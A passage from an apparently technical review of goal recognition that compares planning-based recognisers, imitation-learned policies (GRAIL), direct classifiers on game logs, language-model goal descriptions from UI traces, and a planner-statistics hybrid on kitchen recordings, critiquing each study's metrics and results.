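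The 71% alone doesn't establish Kasumba and colleagues' conclusion that human behaviour "deviates significantly from optimality", because there is often more than one shortest path. They describe optimal behaviour as picking one of the shortest paths, and a model that has to predict a single move will often be wrong even for a perfectly efficient player. Suppose the goal is three cells to the right and three cells up on an open grid, and a player chooses at random whenever both directions are equally good. The trip takes six moves, and on average the player has a free choice at 4.1 of them. A model that predicts one of the two directions is right half the time at those moves and always right at the others, so its accuracy is 66%. That is lower than the 71% for the people in the experiment, even though this player always takes a shortest path.

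Blocked cells remove some of these ties, so the corresponding figure for the real grids was probably higher. But some of the moves that the shortest-path model failed to predict may have been efficient, and some of the network's advantage may come from learning which of two equally short routes people prefer. An observer can use such preferences, as in the park example, but they are not evidence that people waste steps. A better comparison would count any move along a shortest path as correct, or use the probability each model assigned to the move people made.

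The number of decisions is also puzzling, at about 29 per game, because the longest direct trip across an empty six-by-six grid takes ten moves. Wandering doesn't explain the extra moves. If at least 71% of the 29 moves brought a player one cell closer to the goal, and the rest took them at most one cell further away, players must have started at least 12 moves from the goal on average. That is hardly possible on a grid this small unless blocked cells forced long detours in most games. The count therefore probably includes something besides the moves of 15 completed games.

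The network scored 92% on its training data and 84% on the test data. The shortest-path model scored almost the same on both (73% and 71%), so the test players were not much harder to predict. Most of the gap probably comes from the network memorising details of the training games. Memorising matters more for inferring goals than for predicting moves, because it tends to make a network too confident, and Bayes' rule multiplies the network's probabilities together. Suppose a behaviour model gave the woman's step east a probability of 0.01 if she were heading to the shop, when the correct value was 0.1. That single step would raise the probability that she is going to the workplace to 0.98 instead of 0.83.

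A model can also predict actions well without recognising goals well, because an action helps identify a goal only if its probability differs between goals. A model of a kitchen could score highly by predicting that people open the cupboard first, but if they do this for every meal, the prediction doesn't help identify which meal they are making. In a second experiment, Kasumba and colleagues used the network's probabilities in Bayes' rule, with equal priors, to infer people's goals. They did this to compare redesigned environments and did not test the network against a shortest-path likelihood, so their results don't show how much of the 13-point lead in predicting moves would carry over to recognising goals.

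### GRAIL and its three ways of imitating

Elhadad and colleagues (2026) tested goal recognition directly with a system called GRAIL. It trains a separate policy for each candidate goal on demonstrations of actors pursuing that goal, rather than training one model that takes the goal as an input. The demonstrations can start in different places and do not have to be efficient. GRAIL compares a new sequence of actions with what each policy would have done in the same situations and returns the goal whose policy fits best. Elhadad and colleagues tried three methods of training the policies.

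Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from recorded behaviour. It treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem, adjusting the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in the recorded situations, and it needs no simulator. A cloned policy can go badly wrong when it acts on its own, because one mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more mistakes. A goal recogniser mostly avoids this problem because it uses the policy only to predict actions in situations that the real actor has reached.

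GAIL, or generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the policy, acts in a simulator. The other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The policy earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its actions as recorded ones. As training alternates between the two networks, the policy comes to visit the same situations, and take the same actions in them, about as often as the demonstrators did.

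AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, works in a similar way but also learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. It therefore produces both a policy and an estimate of what the actor was trying to achieve, but GRAIL uses only the policy.

Explaining behaviour by a reward brings back part of the assumption of efficiency that learning was supposed to remove, because the learned policy still pursues the reward efficiently. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) shows how this can fail. It generated 100 paths from a simulated actor with limited attention, moving among cones and patches of ice, then searched for the combination of rewards, randomness and short-sightedness that best reproduced them. The original actor crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the best-fitting model crossed the first and largely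 avoided the second. It is hard to describe an actor that fails to notice ice as one that likes or dislikes it. AIRL can learn more flexible rewards than the ones in this test and may do better. Behavioural cloning avoids the problem because it doesn't need to explain why the actor did something.

### The score is not a probability

GRAIL does not use Bayes' rule. It gives each goal the score

score(g) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π(s, g) − a‖²

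where the sum runs over the T observed actions, a is what the actor did in situation s, and π(s, g) is what the policy for goal g would have done there. The score is the average squared error with a minus sign, so the best possible score is zero.

For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, this is close to the two-stage method. If actions are normally distributed around the policy's prediction, with the same spread everywhere, the goal with the smallest squared error also has the highest likelihood. When the actions are discrete choices, the two methods can disagree. Suppose a walker who can go in four directions steps east. The policy for one goal gave east a probability of 0.4 and each other direction 0.2, while the policy for another gave east 0.45 and north 0.55. The squared errors are 0.48 and 0.61, so the first goal fits better by that measure. Under Bayes' rule with equal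 priors, the second goal is more probable, because its policy gave east a higher probability.

The score also doesn't show how certain the answer is. Under Bayes' rule, ten steps that each slightly favour one goal add up to strong evidence, but averaging over those ten steps gives the same score as a single one. A kitchen robot that should fetch a pan only when it is at least 90% sure of the meal couldn't use the score to decide. The formula also has no place for a prior. Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilities as a goal for future work, meaning that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence would turn out right 80% of the time.

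### How GRAIL performed

All the actors in the GRAIL experiments were simulated. The most favourable result comes from a version of the park example on a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. Elhadad and colleagues programmed the actor to go north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. Both routes were as short as any alternative. Given the first 20% to 40% of the path, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how to reach each goal, had an F-score of 0.3 to 0.5, no better than guessing. It seems to have trained mostly on routes that started east for both goals, so it had no data showing that this actor started east for only one of them.

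The experiment shows that the idea works, but it is an easy test because the actor's habit reveals its goal almost immediately and the actor never departs from that habit. A person who takes the park route on nine trips out of ten would sometimes mislead the same model, and the model could not learn to tell the two goals apart if a person's habits were the same for both.

The other grid tests used up to six goals and two kinds of actor. "Optimal" actors took a shortest path, while "suboptimal" ones followed the same path but made pointless turns on the spot. The table gives the average F-scores over ten runs for the smallest and largest sets of goals.

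| Actor | Goals | Path observed | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
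| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With suboptimal actors, learning from demonstrations helped most when there were many goals. With only two goals, GRAQL scored higher than GAIL and AIRL at every level of observation, and slightly higher than behavioural cloning when a tenth of the path was observed. With optimal actors, GRAQL had the highest score in every test with two or four goals, and GAIL did best with six. Behavioural cloning takes the least compute to train of the GRAIL versions and often did best with suboptimal actors, but with optimal actors it scored below GRAQL in all nine tests, more consistently than the other versions did.

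Many of these differences are uncertain because there were only ten demonstrations per goal, seven for training and three for testing, and results varied widely between runs. With six goals and 10% of a suboptimal actor's path, the 95% confidence intervals for GRAQL (0.20 to 0.41) and behavioural cloning (0.34 to 0.50) overlap. GAIL's advantage is clearer, since with 30% of the path and the same number of goals, its interval is 0.77 to 0.82, just above GRAQL's 0.38 to 0.76.

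The suboptimal actors are also a poor stand-in for people. Their extra turns are unrelated to the goal, so a recogniser does better if it learns to ignore them. But people's detours can depend on where they are going and can make one goal look like another. Of the grid tests, only the one based on the park example includes a habit of this kind.

The same limitation applies to the tests on a simulated robot arm, where the recogniser chose between four goals after seeing 2% of a movement. Elhadad and colleagues added random noise to the arm's actions and compared GRAIL with DRACO, which trains a neural network to reach each goal. Behavioural cloning did best at every noise level and beat DRACO by up to about 0.4 in F-score. The researchers see this as a sign that cloned policies absorb systematic deviations. But the noise was random and averaged zero, so it should largely cancel out over 150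 demonstrations per goal. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations and test movements came from the same trained controller, whereas DRACO had to learn its own way of reaching each goal. The result supports learning from the actor the observer will later watch, but it doesn't show that cloning can cope with the way people deviate. For movements without noise, GRAIL is level with DRACO or slightly behind according to the paper's introduction, but every version of GRAIL is ahead in the results section.

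Learning from demonstrations was faster than learning by trial and error. On the grid, behavioural cloning took about five seconds per goal to train, GAIL about one minute and AIRL about four minutes, compared with roughly five minutes for GRAQL, which uses trial and error. All versions recognised a goal in under a second. These training times exclude collecting demonstrations, which takes almost no effort in a simulation but much more with people. The environment also always worked the same way in testing as in training.

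### How much of the behaviour to learn

Researchers with human data sometimes take the cautious option of keeping the formula for a noisily rational actor and fitting only its parameters. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does this for a system that helps a person steer a cursor. Its formula makes a movement less likely the further it departs from the best movement towards a given goal. Fitting the formula to 1,968 cursor paths with known goals gave a β of 10 and put 70% of the weight on errors in direction. A few parameters are easy to fit and check, but they can't represent a person's habit of approaching a button from the left.

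*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β vary with the situation, so that a person can be careful at one point and careless at another. It also proposes a suitable test of whether this helps, but the human data had not yet been collected. The model would learn each person's weaknesses from some of their paths, then see only the beginning of other paths by the same person. The test would compare the probability it gave the true goal with the probability from ordinary Boltzmann rationality. Like ordinary Boltzmann rationality, this model could not represent the man who usually takes the longer way along the canal.

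*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) compared a likelihood estimated from human data with likelihoods from planners, but it tested how well they predicted human observers' judgements, not the actor's true goal. The likelihood based on data explained people's judgements much better than the cost-difference method of Ramírez and Geffner. On some maps, which the researchers had designed to make the actions uninformative, the cost-difference method could only give both goals equal weight. A planner that worked out its route step by step, instead of all at once in advance, also did much better than the cost-difference method. A more realistic planner may therefore provide part of what recorded behaviour adds.

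Language models can also supply the likelihood. *MMToM-QA* (2024), which tests whether programs can work out what a person wants and believes, gives a language model, GPT-J or LLaMA 2, a text description of the situation, a possible goal and the places where the person might think the object is. The probability that the model assigns to the person's actual next action is then used as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This is repeated for each combination of goal and belief, so the recogniser can infer that someone walking to the wrong cupboard may be looking for a glass and be mistaken about where it is. A recogniser that assumes the person knows where everything is would count the same walk as evidence that the glass is not the goal.

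In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with real people in a game based on Minecraft, where players build houses from blocks. They trained an assistant to help without knowing which house the player has in mind. They argue that the planning-based models of people in earlier work can differ greatly from real behaviour, so they trained the assistant alongside a model of a human player learned by imitation. Their best human models combined imitation with a search through possible future moves.

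In simulation, the human model working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant's help, it needed about 158 actions and completed 80%, on houses that had not appeared in training. When real people played, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the learned human model and how much from the assistant's planning.

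The game has more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't apply Bayes' rule to them one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network on games played with the model of human behaviour. The network learns to use everything that has happened so far in a game to predict the player's next action and the reward for each possible move. This teaches it to infer goals from actions without calculating a likelihood for each house.

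## The case for predicting the goal directly from recorded actions

An observer who only wants to know the goal can train a classifier to predict it directly from the actions, without a behaviour model. Each training example pairs a recorded sequence of actions with the goal it led to.

Suppose the records of the woman who likes the park contain ten walks to the shop, one of which started east, and ten walks to work, five of which started east. Of the six walks that started east, five ended at work, so a classifier that counts past walks gives work a probability of 5/6, or 0.83. Bayes' rule gave the same answer with equal priors, but the classifier reaches it without estimating how likely each action is for each goal.

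Long sequences rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually train a model that can generalise from similar ones. They first turn each action into numbers, often by one-hot encoding. Each action becomes a list with one position for every possible action, with a one at the position of the action that occurred and zeros everywhere else. The encoding doesn't capture what an action does, so "open the oven" is no closer to "take out a baking tray" than to "feed the cat", and the model has to learn any connection from the records. The model then outputs a score for each goal.

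Supporters of this method like that it needs only a list of goals and records of people reaching them, with no map, action costs or description of what actions do. After training, it answers almost instantly because it doesn't search for plans. It can also use actions that indicate a goal but don't help achieve it. If a man always puts on his reading glasses before he leaves for the library, a classifier can learn to predict the library from the glasses. A planner can't use them as evidence, because putting them on doesn't get him there any sooner. A behaviour model could also learn this pattern, so this is an advantage over planners but not over the two-stage method.

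### Players who are still exploring

Games provide long records of human behaviour, and researchers have used them for goal recognition since the 1990s. An early project trained Bayesian networks on logs from a text adventure with thousands of possible actions and locations. The networks represented how variables such as a player's location, last action and current quest depend on one another, and predicted the player's quest, next action and next location.

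Much of the later work uses Crystal Island, a science game in which pupils investigate a disease outbreak at a research camp. *Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games* (Ha, Rowe and colleagues, 2011) uses data from 137 of an original 153 eighth-grade pupils. The pupils took 77,182 actions and reached 893 goals, an average of 86 actions per goal. The seven possible goals were talking to each of five characters, testing contaminated food in the laboratory and submitting a diagnosis.

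The game tells pupils to solve the mystery but doesn't list these goals, so pupils often discover a goal by wandering. A pupil may walk into the dining hall to look around, notice the cook and start a conversation. A planning-based recogniser looks for a goal that would make the walk efficient, but the pupil had no such goal while walking there. A direct classifier only needs some pattern in what pupils do before they reach each goal. For example, the camp's virus and bacteria experts are in the same building, so a pupil who has just spoken to one is likely to speak to the other soon.

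This flexibility comes partly from how Ha and colleagues labelled the data. They labelled every action with the next goal the pupil reached, then deleted the action that reached it, because it would have revealed the goal. If a pupil wandered for 80 actions and then came across the cook, all 80 are labelled "speak to the cook". The classifier therefore learns to predict what a pupil will achieve next, which isn't always what the pupil is trying to do. Such predictions are enough for preparing the cook's dialogue in a game, but they are weaker evidence that a classifier can recognise intentions.

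Their classifier used 13 handwritten rules linking actions, locations and progress in the story to goals, with weights learned from the data. It predicted the right goal for 48% of actions, compared with 40% for a simpler model that used only the current action and its circumstances, and 27% for always guessing the most common goal, the laboratory test. Adding the previous action to the simpler model reduced its score to 33%, probably because most pairs of actions were too rare to learn from.

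In *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games*, Min, Ha and colleagues (2014) replaced the handwritten rules with a neural network and reached 62% accuracy on the same pupils. The best version used the last five actions and the goals the pupil had already reached. Across all the versions they tried, average accuracy rose from 49% with one action to 60% with five. Including the target of each action, such as the character the pupil spoke to, didn't help.

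*Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Min, Mott and colleagues) then used an LSTM, a network that processes actions one at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. A follow-up paper, *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* (Min, Baikadi and colleagues, 2016), compared the LSTM with the earlier neural network and an improved set of weighted rules. It also added a second game for younger children, with 828 pupils, 12 goals and 811,647 actions.

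| Game | Model | Right goal, all actions | Right goal at last action | Point of settling, if right at the end | Point of settling, all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weighted rules | 55% | 49% | 31% | 68% |
| First | Earlier network | 62% | 70% | 41% | 63% |
| First | LSTM | 66% | 71% | 33% | 53% |
| Second | Weighted rules | 24% | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| Second | Earlier network | 32% | 50% | 47% | 76% |
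| Second | LSTM | 35% | 56% | 54% | 76% |

The last two columns measure how far through the sequence each model was when it settled on the right goal for good, so lower is better. The first of these columns leaves out sequences in which the model's final answer was wrong. The weighted rules have the lowest figure in the first game, 31%, but it excludes about half of their sequences. A classifier that always gave the same goal would have an even lower figure, because whenever it was right, it would have been right from the first action. The last column includes the sequences that end on the wrong goal and counts each as slightly more than 100%. By that measure, the LSTM was clearly the earliest in the first game and tied with the earlier network in the second.

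The second game provided ten times as much data, yet the LSTM was right only 35% of the time, compared with 13.5% for always guessing the most common goal. Having more goals to choose from makes the task harder. The classifier also assumed that every action led to a single goal, but the children could work on several quests at once, and more records of the same kind wouldn't fix that mismatch.

A classifier can also use information about behaviour that doesn't change the game, such as where a player is looking. A planner that models only the effects of actions would ignore this. Min, Mott and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, added records of players' gaze and found, in data from 140 players, that this improved both accuracy and early prediction.

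A neural network's reasons for picking a goal are harder to inspect than a planner's. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, tried to fix this by learning a small flow chart for each goal. Each observation moves the chart from one state to another, and some states mean "yes, this is the goal". An engineer can read the chart, edit it, or use it to find the smallest change to the sequence that would have changed the answer. On the 893 Crystal Island sequences, the charts identified 78% of goals from the full sequence and an LSTM identified 87%. With only 283 sequences from sensors in a real home, the charts and the LSTM both scored under 60%, and the simplest classifier, which ignored the order of observations, did best at 66%.

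Min and colleagues consider it infeasible to use a planner that assumes rational players. This is plausible given how much the pupils wandered, but none of these game studies ran a planning-based recogniser on the same pupils to see how well it would do.

### Two classifiers against a planner

*Goal recognition via model-based and model-free techniques*, by Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru, compares two learned classifiers with a planning-based recogniser, though not on people. One classifier was an LSTM, and the other used boosted trees, a collection of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The planning-based recogniser counted landmarks, which are unavoidable steps towards a goal.

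The experiments used four domains. In the first, a robot arm stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The second is logistics, in which trucks and an aeroplane deliver ten packages among ten cities. In the third, a robot crosses a grid with locked cells, and in the fourth, bank clients receive their pay and save for a house or college fees. Each domain had two settings. One had two possible goals, one of which was the true goal 80% of the time. The other had five or ten possible goals and random starting positions. The classifiers trained on 10,000 sequences in most settings, and each test used 100 new ones. The table gives the percentage of goals each method identified after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the actions.

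| Domain | Goals | Landmark planner | Boosted trees | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 2 | 69, 76, 86, 86 | 79, 92, 97, 96 | 79, 79, 79, 79 |
| Blocks | 5 | 23, 23, 44, 64 | 41, 41, 64, 64 | 12, 24, 31, 78 |
| Logistics | 2 | 68, 81, 81, 81 | 75, 75, 75, 87 | 79, 79, 79, 79 |
| Logistics | 10 | 10, 24, 50, 69 | 14, 44, 45, 47 | 12, 21, 48, 49 |
| Grid | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 77, 94, 94, 96 | 78, 94, 96, 98 |
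| Grid | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15, 29, 55, 59 | 5, 11, 19, 21 |
| Banking | 2 | could not run | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Banking | 10 | could not run | 12, 34, 55, 74 | 10, 9, 9, 9 |

The planner's best result came in logistics with ten goals. With 70% of the actions, it identified 69% of the goals, compared with 47% for the trees and 49% for the LSTM. Packages can be moved in many different orders, so the same goal can produce very different sequences of actions, but a package that has to cross the country must always go on the aeroplane. With only 30% of the actions, however, the trees identified 44% of the goals and the planner 24%, so the trees would have been the better choice for an observer who needed an early answer.

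Elsewhere the trees mostly won, but half of those wins provide little evidence about planning in general. The grid offers so many routes that it has no useful landmarks, so landmark counting scored 1% with two goals, where tossing a coin would get 50%. The cost-difference method doesn't need landmarks and would probably have done much better, although Borrajo and colleagues point out that computing optimal plans for every goal can take too long. The planner couldn't run in the banking domain because it had no way to represent an account balance. The remaining evidence comes from the blocks, where the trees were ahead at almost every stage, and logistics, where the results were mixed.

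The classifiers also answered faster than the planner, which took between about a thousand and more than a million times as long. Training the classifiers takes time, but engineers only have to do it once for a given set of goals.

One of the banking settings tests the claim about actions that signal a goal without serving it. The researchers added an extra first step, opening a savings account, to every sequence that ended in buying a house. The account doesn't help with either purchase, so a planner has no basis for connecting it with the house. The trees identified every goal from the first tenth of the actions. The LSTM scored 80% however many of the actions it was given, the same as always guessing the more common goal. It missed a perfect clue, so a model won't necessarily find a signal that the records contain. The researchers hadn't tuned the network for the task, but in logistics,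 where they tried longer training and a larger network, it barely improved.

A planning program called LAMA, rather than people, generated all of the behaviour in this comparison. The researchers used the first plan it found for each problem, which is often not the shortest, so the sequences include unnecessary steps. Because one program produced them all, these steps probably follow similar patterns, which a classifier can learn from 10,000 examples. People are less consistent, and Crystal Island produced only 893 sequences. The savings account was the only human-like quirk, and the researchers added it themselves. The comparison shows what the classifiers can learn from plentiful, regular data, but not which method recognises people's goals better.

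### Goals written out in words

The classifiers above choose from a fixed list of goals. *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* (Amado, Aires and colleagues, 2018) loosened this restriction for picture puzzles. Its network, also trained on a planner's solutions, produces 36 yes-or-no values that a second network turns into an image of the finished puzzle. The system can therefore output a goal that never appeared in its training data.

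More recent work uses language models to describe a computer user's goal in a sentence, given a sequence of screenshots and what the user did on each screen. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) treats this as the reverse of automation, in which a program receives an instruction and produces clicks. Researchers can therefore reuse data collected for automation, with the recorded actions as the input and the instruction as the output.

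A click at one point on a screen reveals almost nothing by itself. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), a model that can interpret images compares the screenshots before and after each click and describes what the user did. A language model then groups these descriptions into larger activities, which the researchers treat as the smallest unit from which a program can infer intent.

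Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, built a similar two-step system from models small enough to run on a phone, so that screenshots need not leave the device. The first step summarises each action, using the screens before and after it for context. The second turns the summaries into a statement of the user's goal. The summaries tended to include speculation about what the user wanted, so the researchers added a separate field for speculation and discarded its contents.

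When a system doesn't choose from a list of goals, its answer can be partly right. Suppose a user wants to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the system answers "book the cheapest flight to Los Angeles". Cohen and colleagues split both statements into facts and compare them. Two of the system's three facts are correct, and it found two of the user's three, so its precision, recall and F-score are all 0.67. On records of people using websites, their two-step system, which uses a small model, scored 0.75. The same model scored 0.66 when it worked in one step, and a much larger model from the same family scored 0.73. On phone records, the two-step system scored 0.63, about the same as the larger model.

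Perfect scores aren't a realistic target, because even people don't fully agree. When people described the same recordings, their descriptions matched for 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions. A user may pick a flight for its price or its departure time, and the clicks look the same. The recorded goal can also be impossible to recover. If the instruction was to delete all emails from a certain sender and there were none, the recording only shows a search. When experts wrote new descriptions for 100 phone sessions, the two-step system's score on those sessions rose from 0.60 to 0.70, which suggests that many of its apparent errors were faults in the labels.

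Open-ended answers can also include invented details, an error that a classifier choosing among seven options can't make. The second step of this system initially learned to make this error because its training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete statements of the goal. The researchers removed from those statements anything the summaries didn't support. This raised precision from 0.76 to 0.81, although 8% of the facts in the system's answers were still invented.

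Most of this work describes a session after it has ended, which is easier than recognising a goal in time to help. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* assumes that the user succeeded, so the last screen often shows the result. *FC-MIR* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming complete, tidy recordings, and tries to predict what a phone user will do next from an unfinished one. For instance, someone who has just searched for restaurants may next check their locations or prices.

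In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on messier behaviour. They asked 54 novices to think aloud while working on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and recorded 67.5 hours in total. The labels are better evidence of intention than those from Crystal Island because they come from what users said they were trying to do, not what they eventually did. A language model drafted the labels and three wrong alternatives for each, and the researchers checked them. The models being tested saw only the screen and had no training for the task. The best of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the user's immediate goal from the four options 71% of the time, and the weakest did so 44% of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

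These users also changed their minds. Someone might move a picture several times and then put it back, which looks like wasted effort but helps them decide what they like. Repeatedly clicking "undo" can mean that a user is confused or is carefully refining their work. A single label for the whole session would hide this, so Yang and colleagues asked about the goal of each short segment.

They also measured how useful it is to know the goal. GPT-4o mini chose the right kind of help for 43% of segments when it was told whether the user was, for example, exploring or frustrated, and for 80% when it was also told the user's goal. But the researchers supplied the correct goal. An assistant that had to infer the goal would sometimes get it wrong and offer the wrong help.

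### Common goals and telling actions

The main objection to direct classifiers is that they learn which goals are common as well as what actions indicate about the goal, and their accuracy doesn't show how much of each they have learned. Suppose the woman's records contained 30 walks to the shop instead of ten, but the same proportion of them began east. Three walks to the shop and five to work would then have begun east, so after a step east the classifier would give work a probability of only 5/8, or 0.63, even though her routes to each place hadn't changed.

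The LSTM in the comparison with the planner is an extreme case. In three of the four settings with two goals, its score stayed at 79% or 80% however many actions it received, so it had apparently learned only that one goal was more common. Such a network would never recognise the rarer goal, so despite its score, a bank couldn't use it to detect the few customers who are committing fraud.

The Crystal Island classifiers learned more than which goal is most common, since the LSTM scored 66% while always guessing that goal scored 27%. But some of the improvement may come from learning which goal usually comes next, because the network's input includes the goals a pupil has already reached. It can learn this pattern without learning much about what the latest actions mean.

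Supporters can reply that base rates are informative. An observer using Bayes' rule should also favour the shop if the woman goes there three times as often. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* requires the model to give the goal most likely in the dataset when a session fits several. This works as long as each goal is as common in use as in the data. In the web and phone recordings, however, people were carrying out tasks that researchers had given them, so the goal frequencies reflect what the researchers asked for and may differ from what users want.

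Engineers can sometimes correct for this. If they know how common each goal was in training, they can divide the classifier's probability for each goal by that goal's frequency. After a step east, the classifier's odds are 5 to 3 in favour of work. Its training data contained three walks to the shop for every walk to work, so multiplying the odds for work by three gives 5 to 1, which is the original probability of 0.83. Shvo and colleagues make the correction simpler by keeping the frequency of each goal as a separate term when they combine their flow charts.

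The correction relies on accurate probabilities, and it can't supply knowledge the classifier never gained. It would give each goal a probability of one half if applied to the LSTM that learned only the 80/20 split. It is also hard to apply to a goal written in words, because there is no fixed list of goals whose frequencies an engineer could count and divide out.

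## The case for combining a planner with learned statistics

A planner ignores actions that signal a goal without serving it, and a classifier has little to learn from when recordings are scarce. Some researchers therefore combine the two. Wilken and Cohausz argue for this with an invented example set in a smart home.

### Two beers and a trip to the toilet

A woman fetches a beer from the fridge, drinks it on the couch while watching television, then fetches and drinks another. She gets up, goes to the kitchen and walks along the hallway to the toilet. The home's recogniser starts with equal priors for four goals: preparing a meal, watching television, using the shower and using the toilet.

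A human observer might guess the toilet early because of the beer. A planning-based recogniser can't, because no optimal plan for any of the four goals includes drinking beer. Drinking it is the same detour on the way to every goal, so it doesn't favour any of them. Wilken and Cohausz ran goal mirroring and the cost-difference method on this example and got identical results. They then averaged these with the output of a statistical model that links beer with the toilet. The table shows the probability of each goal from the moment she finishes the second beer.

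| Steps since the beer | Planner: meal | TV | Shower | Toilet | Combined: meal | TV | Shower | Toilet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
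| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The planner can't separate the toilet from the shower until the fifth step, when she is already standing at the toilet. The combined recogniser ranks the toilet first from the first step. But this improves the ranking more than the confidence. If the home waits until the toilet is more likely than not, it will wait until the fifth step with either recogniser.

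Wilken and Cohausz also gave the planner only the last six steps, without the beer. The shower and toilet were again tied until the fifth step, when the toilet's probability rose to 0.65, compared with 0.73 with the beer. The beer therefore made a small difference, although they conclude that it made none. The difference arose because the cost-difference formula gives the leading goal a higher probability when an actor wastes effort, as Masters and Sardina showed, and not because the planner linked beer to the toilet.

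Wilken and Cohausz had no recordings of this scenario, so they set the statistical model's parameters by hand. Because the average gives the planner and the statistical model equal weight, we can work out the statistical model's probabilities from the table. After the first step, it gave the toilet a probability of 0.33 and the shower 0.11, and this three-to-one ratio is the only reason the combined model rates the toilet as more likely than the shower so early. The example illustrates how a learned link could help, but testing whether such links exist and whether a model can find them requires real recordings.

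### Merging the two estimates

For real data, Wilken and Cohausz use a naive Bayes model, a simple classifier that learns how often each fact about the environment is true when people are pursuing each goal. It then multiplies these frequencies together:

P(state | goal) = P(fact 1 | goal) × P(fact 2 | goal) × …

Suppose a cucumber is on the counter in 80% of the recorded moments when people are making salad and 10% of those when they are making brownies. Flour is out in 5% of the salad moments and 70% of the brownie moments. If the observer sees a cucumber and no flour, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for salad and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for brownies.

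The model is "naive" because it treats the facts as independent once the goal is known. People tend to take out flour and baking powder together, so the model counts much the same evidence twice. But assuming independence means it needs only one number per fact for each goal, which it can estimate from few recordings. The model also ignores how the person reached the current state. A beer that someone drank earlier can affect the result only if the state still records it, for example as an empty bottle.

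One way to combine this model with goal mirroring is a weighted sum:

P(goal | actions) = w × P(goal) from the learned model + (1 − w) × P(goal) from the planner

The weight w grows with the number of training recordings and shrinks as the observer sees more actions. With the settings for the kitchen experiment and three training recordings, w starts at 0.45, falls to 0.25 after about 15 actions and is almost zero after 50. With seven recordings, w takes about 30 actions to fall to 0.25. The learned model never has more than half the weight, but that is enough to determine the ranking at the start, when the planner rates every goal equally.

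A weighted sum can't give a goal a higher probability than the higher of the two it combines. At the fifth step of the beer example, the planner gives the toilet a probability of 0.73 and the statistical model gives it 0.69, so the average is 0.71. But when two sources agree, the observer should usually be more confident than either source alone would justify. Multiplying their probabilities for each goal and rescaling, as Bayes' rule would if the sources were independent, gives 0.97. That is probably too high, because both sources use the woman's location and so aren't independent, but the right value is probably still above 0.71.

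The second method, tie-breaking, uses the planner's answer when the planner ranks a single goal first, and uses the weighted sum only when several goals tie for first. This would be a good rule if the planner never ranked a wrong goal first on its own, and in the beer example it never did.

### Five recipes in a laboratory kitchen

Wilken and Cohausz tested these methods on Carnegie Mellon University recordings of up to 36 people cooking brownies, eggs, a sandwich, a salad or a pizza. The average number of actions per recording ranged from 58 for a sandwich to 111 for brownies. They counted an answer as correct only if the true recipe alone ranked first, because an assistant faced with a tie would have to guess.

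They kept the training sets very small and tested each model on all the remaining recordings. The gains from combining were clearest with three to seven training recordings. By the paper's definition, these numbers are totals across all five recipes, so a training set of three recordings leaves out at least two recipes. The planner can still recognise a recipe that is missing from the training data.

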